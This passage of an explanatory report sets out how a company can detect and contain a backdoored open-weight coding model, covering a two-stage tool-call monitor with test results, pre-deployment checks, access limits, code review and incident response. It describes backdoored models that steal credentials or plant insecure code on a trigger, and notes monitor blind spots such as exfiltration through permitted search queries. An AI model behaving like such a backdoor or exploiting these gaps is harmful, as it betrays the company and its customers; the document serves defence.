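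The company would also have to choose the probe's alarm threshold without any examples of prompts that contain the trigger. If it accepted alarms on 0.1 per cent of ordinary prompts, the probe would raise about ten false alarms a day on an assistant that receives 10,000 requests. Before relying on the probe, the company should plant insecure-code backdoors in copies of the base model and see whether the probe detects them.

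### Checking tool calls

If the assistant acts as an agent, the company can inspect each command before it runs, which requires no access to the weights. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that does this on the credential-stealing agents described earlier.

The monitor has two stages. A small classifier with 66 million parameters labels each command safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. A language model then reads the conversation around each critical command and judges whether the user's request justifies it. The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 commands and trained the classifier on 11,671 others, none of which contained the payload.

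| Monitor | Malicious calls detected | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The recommended version, with Qwen3.5-2B, would raise about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls daily. It sent 42.9 per cent of the test calls to the judge. The published rates imply that about a third of the test calls were malicious, so in ordinary use, with fewer malicious calls, the share sent to the judge should be nearer 16 per cent and the average delay shorter.

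All the malicious calls carried the same payload, an upload to one storage address. The 100 per cent result therefore shows that the monitor recognised this payload in many conversations, but not how often it would catch others. A command that sends data to an address the agent normally uses would probably be harder to spot. Pallakonda and colleagues note that several existing safeguards failed to stop Zhang and Pei's attack, which disguised the theft as a routine search.

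They also tried three checks that a buyer or model repository could make before deployment. In one, they ran the model on ordinary prompts at a high temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. At the highest temperature, the backdoored models made the malicious call on 2 to 4 per cent of prompts without the trigger, while the clean model never did in 12,000 trials. The researchers recognised the call because they already knew its text.

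Another check compared how far each model's weights had moved from the base model's. On the researchers' measure, the backdoored models' weights had moved 1.5 and 2.2 times as far as those of clean models trained with the same recipe. The company could make that comparison only if it knew the publisher's recipe. The remaining check, comparing scores on safety and factuality benchmarks, failed, as ordinary benchmarks had.

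### Limiting what the model can do

Limits on a model's access don't depend on recognising a trigger or a malicious command. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, a model on an isolated machine can't send data to an attacker, whatever its weights contain, and an agent without write access can't delete protected files. The same limits help if a malicious web page or a poisoned stored memory, rather than a backdoor, causes the harmful behaviour.

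Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, since a backdoored model could ignore an instruction in its prompt. For the coding assistant, the company could:

- run it in an isolated environment with a copy of one repository;
- keep passwords and keys out of that environment;
- block outbound connections except to a few necessary servers;
- let it propose changes but not merge or release them;
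- keep backups under an account that it can't use.

Each permitted connection leaves some risk. If the assistant can query an outside search service, it can put stolen text in the query. An internal mirror of the software packages the assistant needs would be safer than access to the public package site. Asking a developer to approve every command helps less than it seems, because people tend to switch to automatic approval once an agent has been reliable for a while.

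Limiting the assistant's access does not stop the payload in the running example, because the payload is insecure code and the company needs the assistant to output code. Once somebody merges that code, it runs with the product's access to customer data and the network, regardless of what the assistant could access. The same problem arises with a model that gives subtly wrong medical or legal advice.

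The company therefore has to check the code the assistant writes. Static analysis can find some common flaws, and tests can confirm that a page refuses visitors who haven't logged in. A reviewer should read any change that handles passwords, permissions or text from users. These checks will miss some flaws, so the company could also bar the assistant from its most sensitive code, such as the login system.

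### The decision record

Suppose the company's checks gave the results below. The backdoored twin could have produced the same results.

| Check | Result | What it rules out or makes less likely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM and advisories | Hash matches; no advisory | A file other than the one listed; a fault already reported for this model | False or incomplete statements about training |
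| Signature | Valid for the publisher's account | Changes after signing | A backdoor planted before signing |
| Files, chat template and code | No malware, custom code or unexplained conditions | Malicious code that the scanners recognise; a trigger in the template | A backdoor in the weights |
| Comparison with the base model | Named base confirmed; score typical of clean fine-tunes | Simple backdoors like those the company planted to test the detector | A backdoor in the base model, or one trained to avoid detection |
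| Microsoft's scanner | No phrase more than doubled the rate of flawed code | A fixed trigger that the model had memorised well | Triggers based on meaning, or poorly memorised ones |
| 3,000 programming answers | Flaw rate similar to the base model's | Frequent failures on ordinary requests | Failures after a rare trigger |

Developers may use the candidate model to draft code in an isolated environment. It may not hold credentials, merge changes or work on login or payment systems. A developer reviews every change, and static analysis runs before each merge.

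A trigger could still make the model write a flaw that both the reviewer and the tools miss. The company can't reliably estimate how likely this is, but it accepts the risk for ordinary code because the model is clearly more useful than the alternatives it tried.

The company will review its decision to deploy the model, and repeat the relevant checks, if it changes the model file, fine-tunes or quantises the model, or gives the assistant a new tool.

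If the model turns out to be bad, the company can use its inventory to trace it. The inventory lists the model's hash, publisher and base model, any copies the company has made, and every system that runs the model or a copy. If an advisory names this file, searching for the hash finds the original, and the company's own records lead to quantised or further fine-tuned copies, which have different hashes. If the advisory names the base model, searching the inventory by base model also finds other models made from it.

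The company would then switch off the affected systems, replace any credentials they could have reached, and delete or inspect the agents' stored memory before restarting them with another model. But switching off the model doesn't repair code it has already written, so the company also records which changes the assistant helped to write and keeps the prompts for as long as its privacy rules allow. If the advisory gives the trigger, the company can search the prompts for it and review the matching changes first. If the trigger is unknown, developers will have to review all the code the assistant helped to write, starting with the parts that handle passwords, permissions and text from users.
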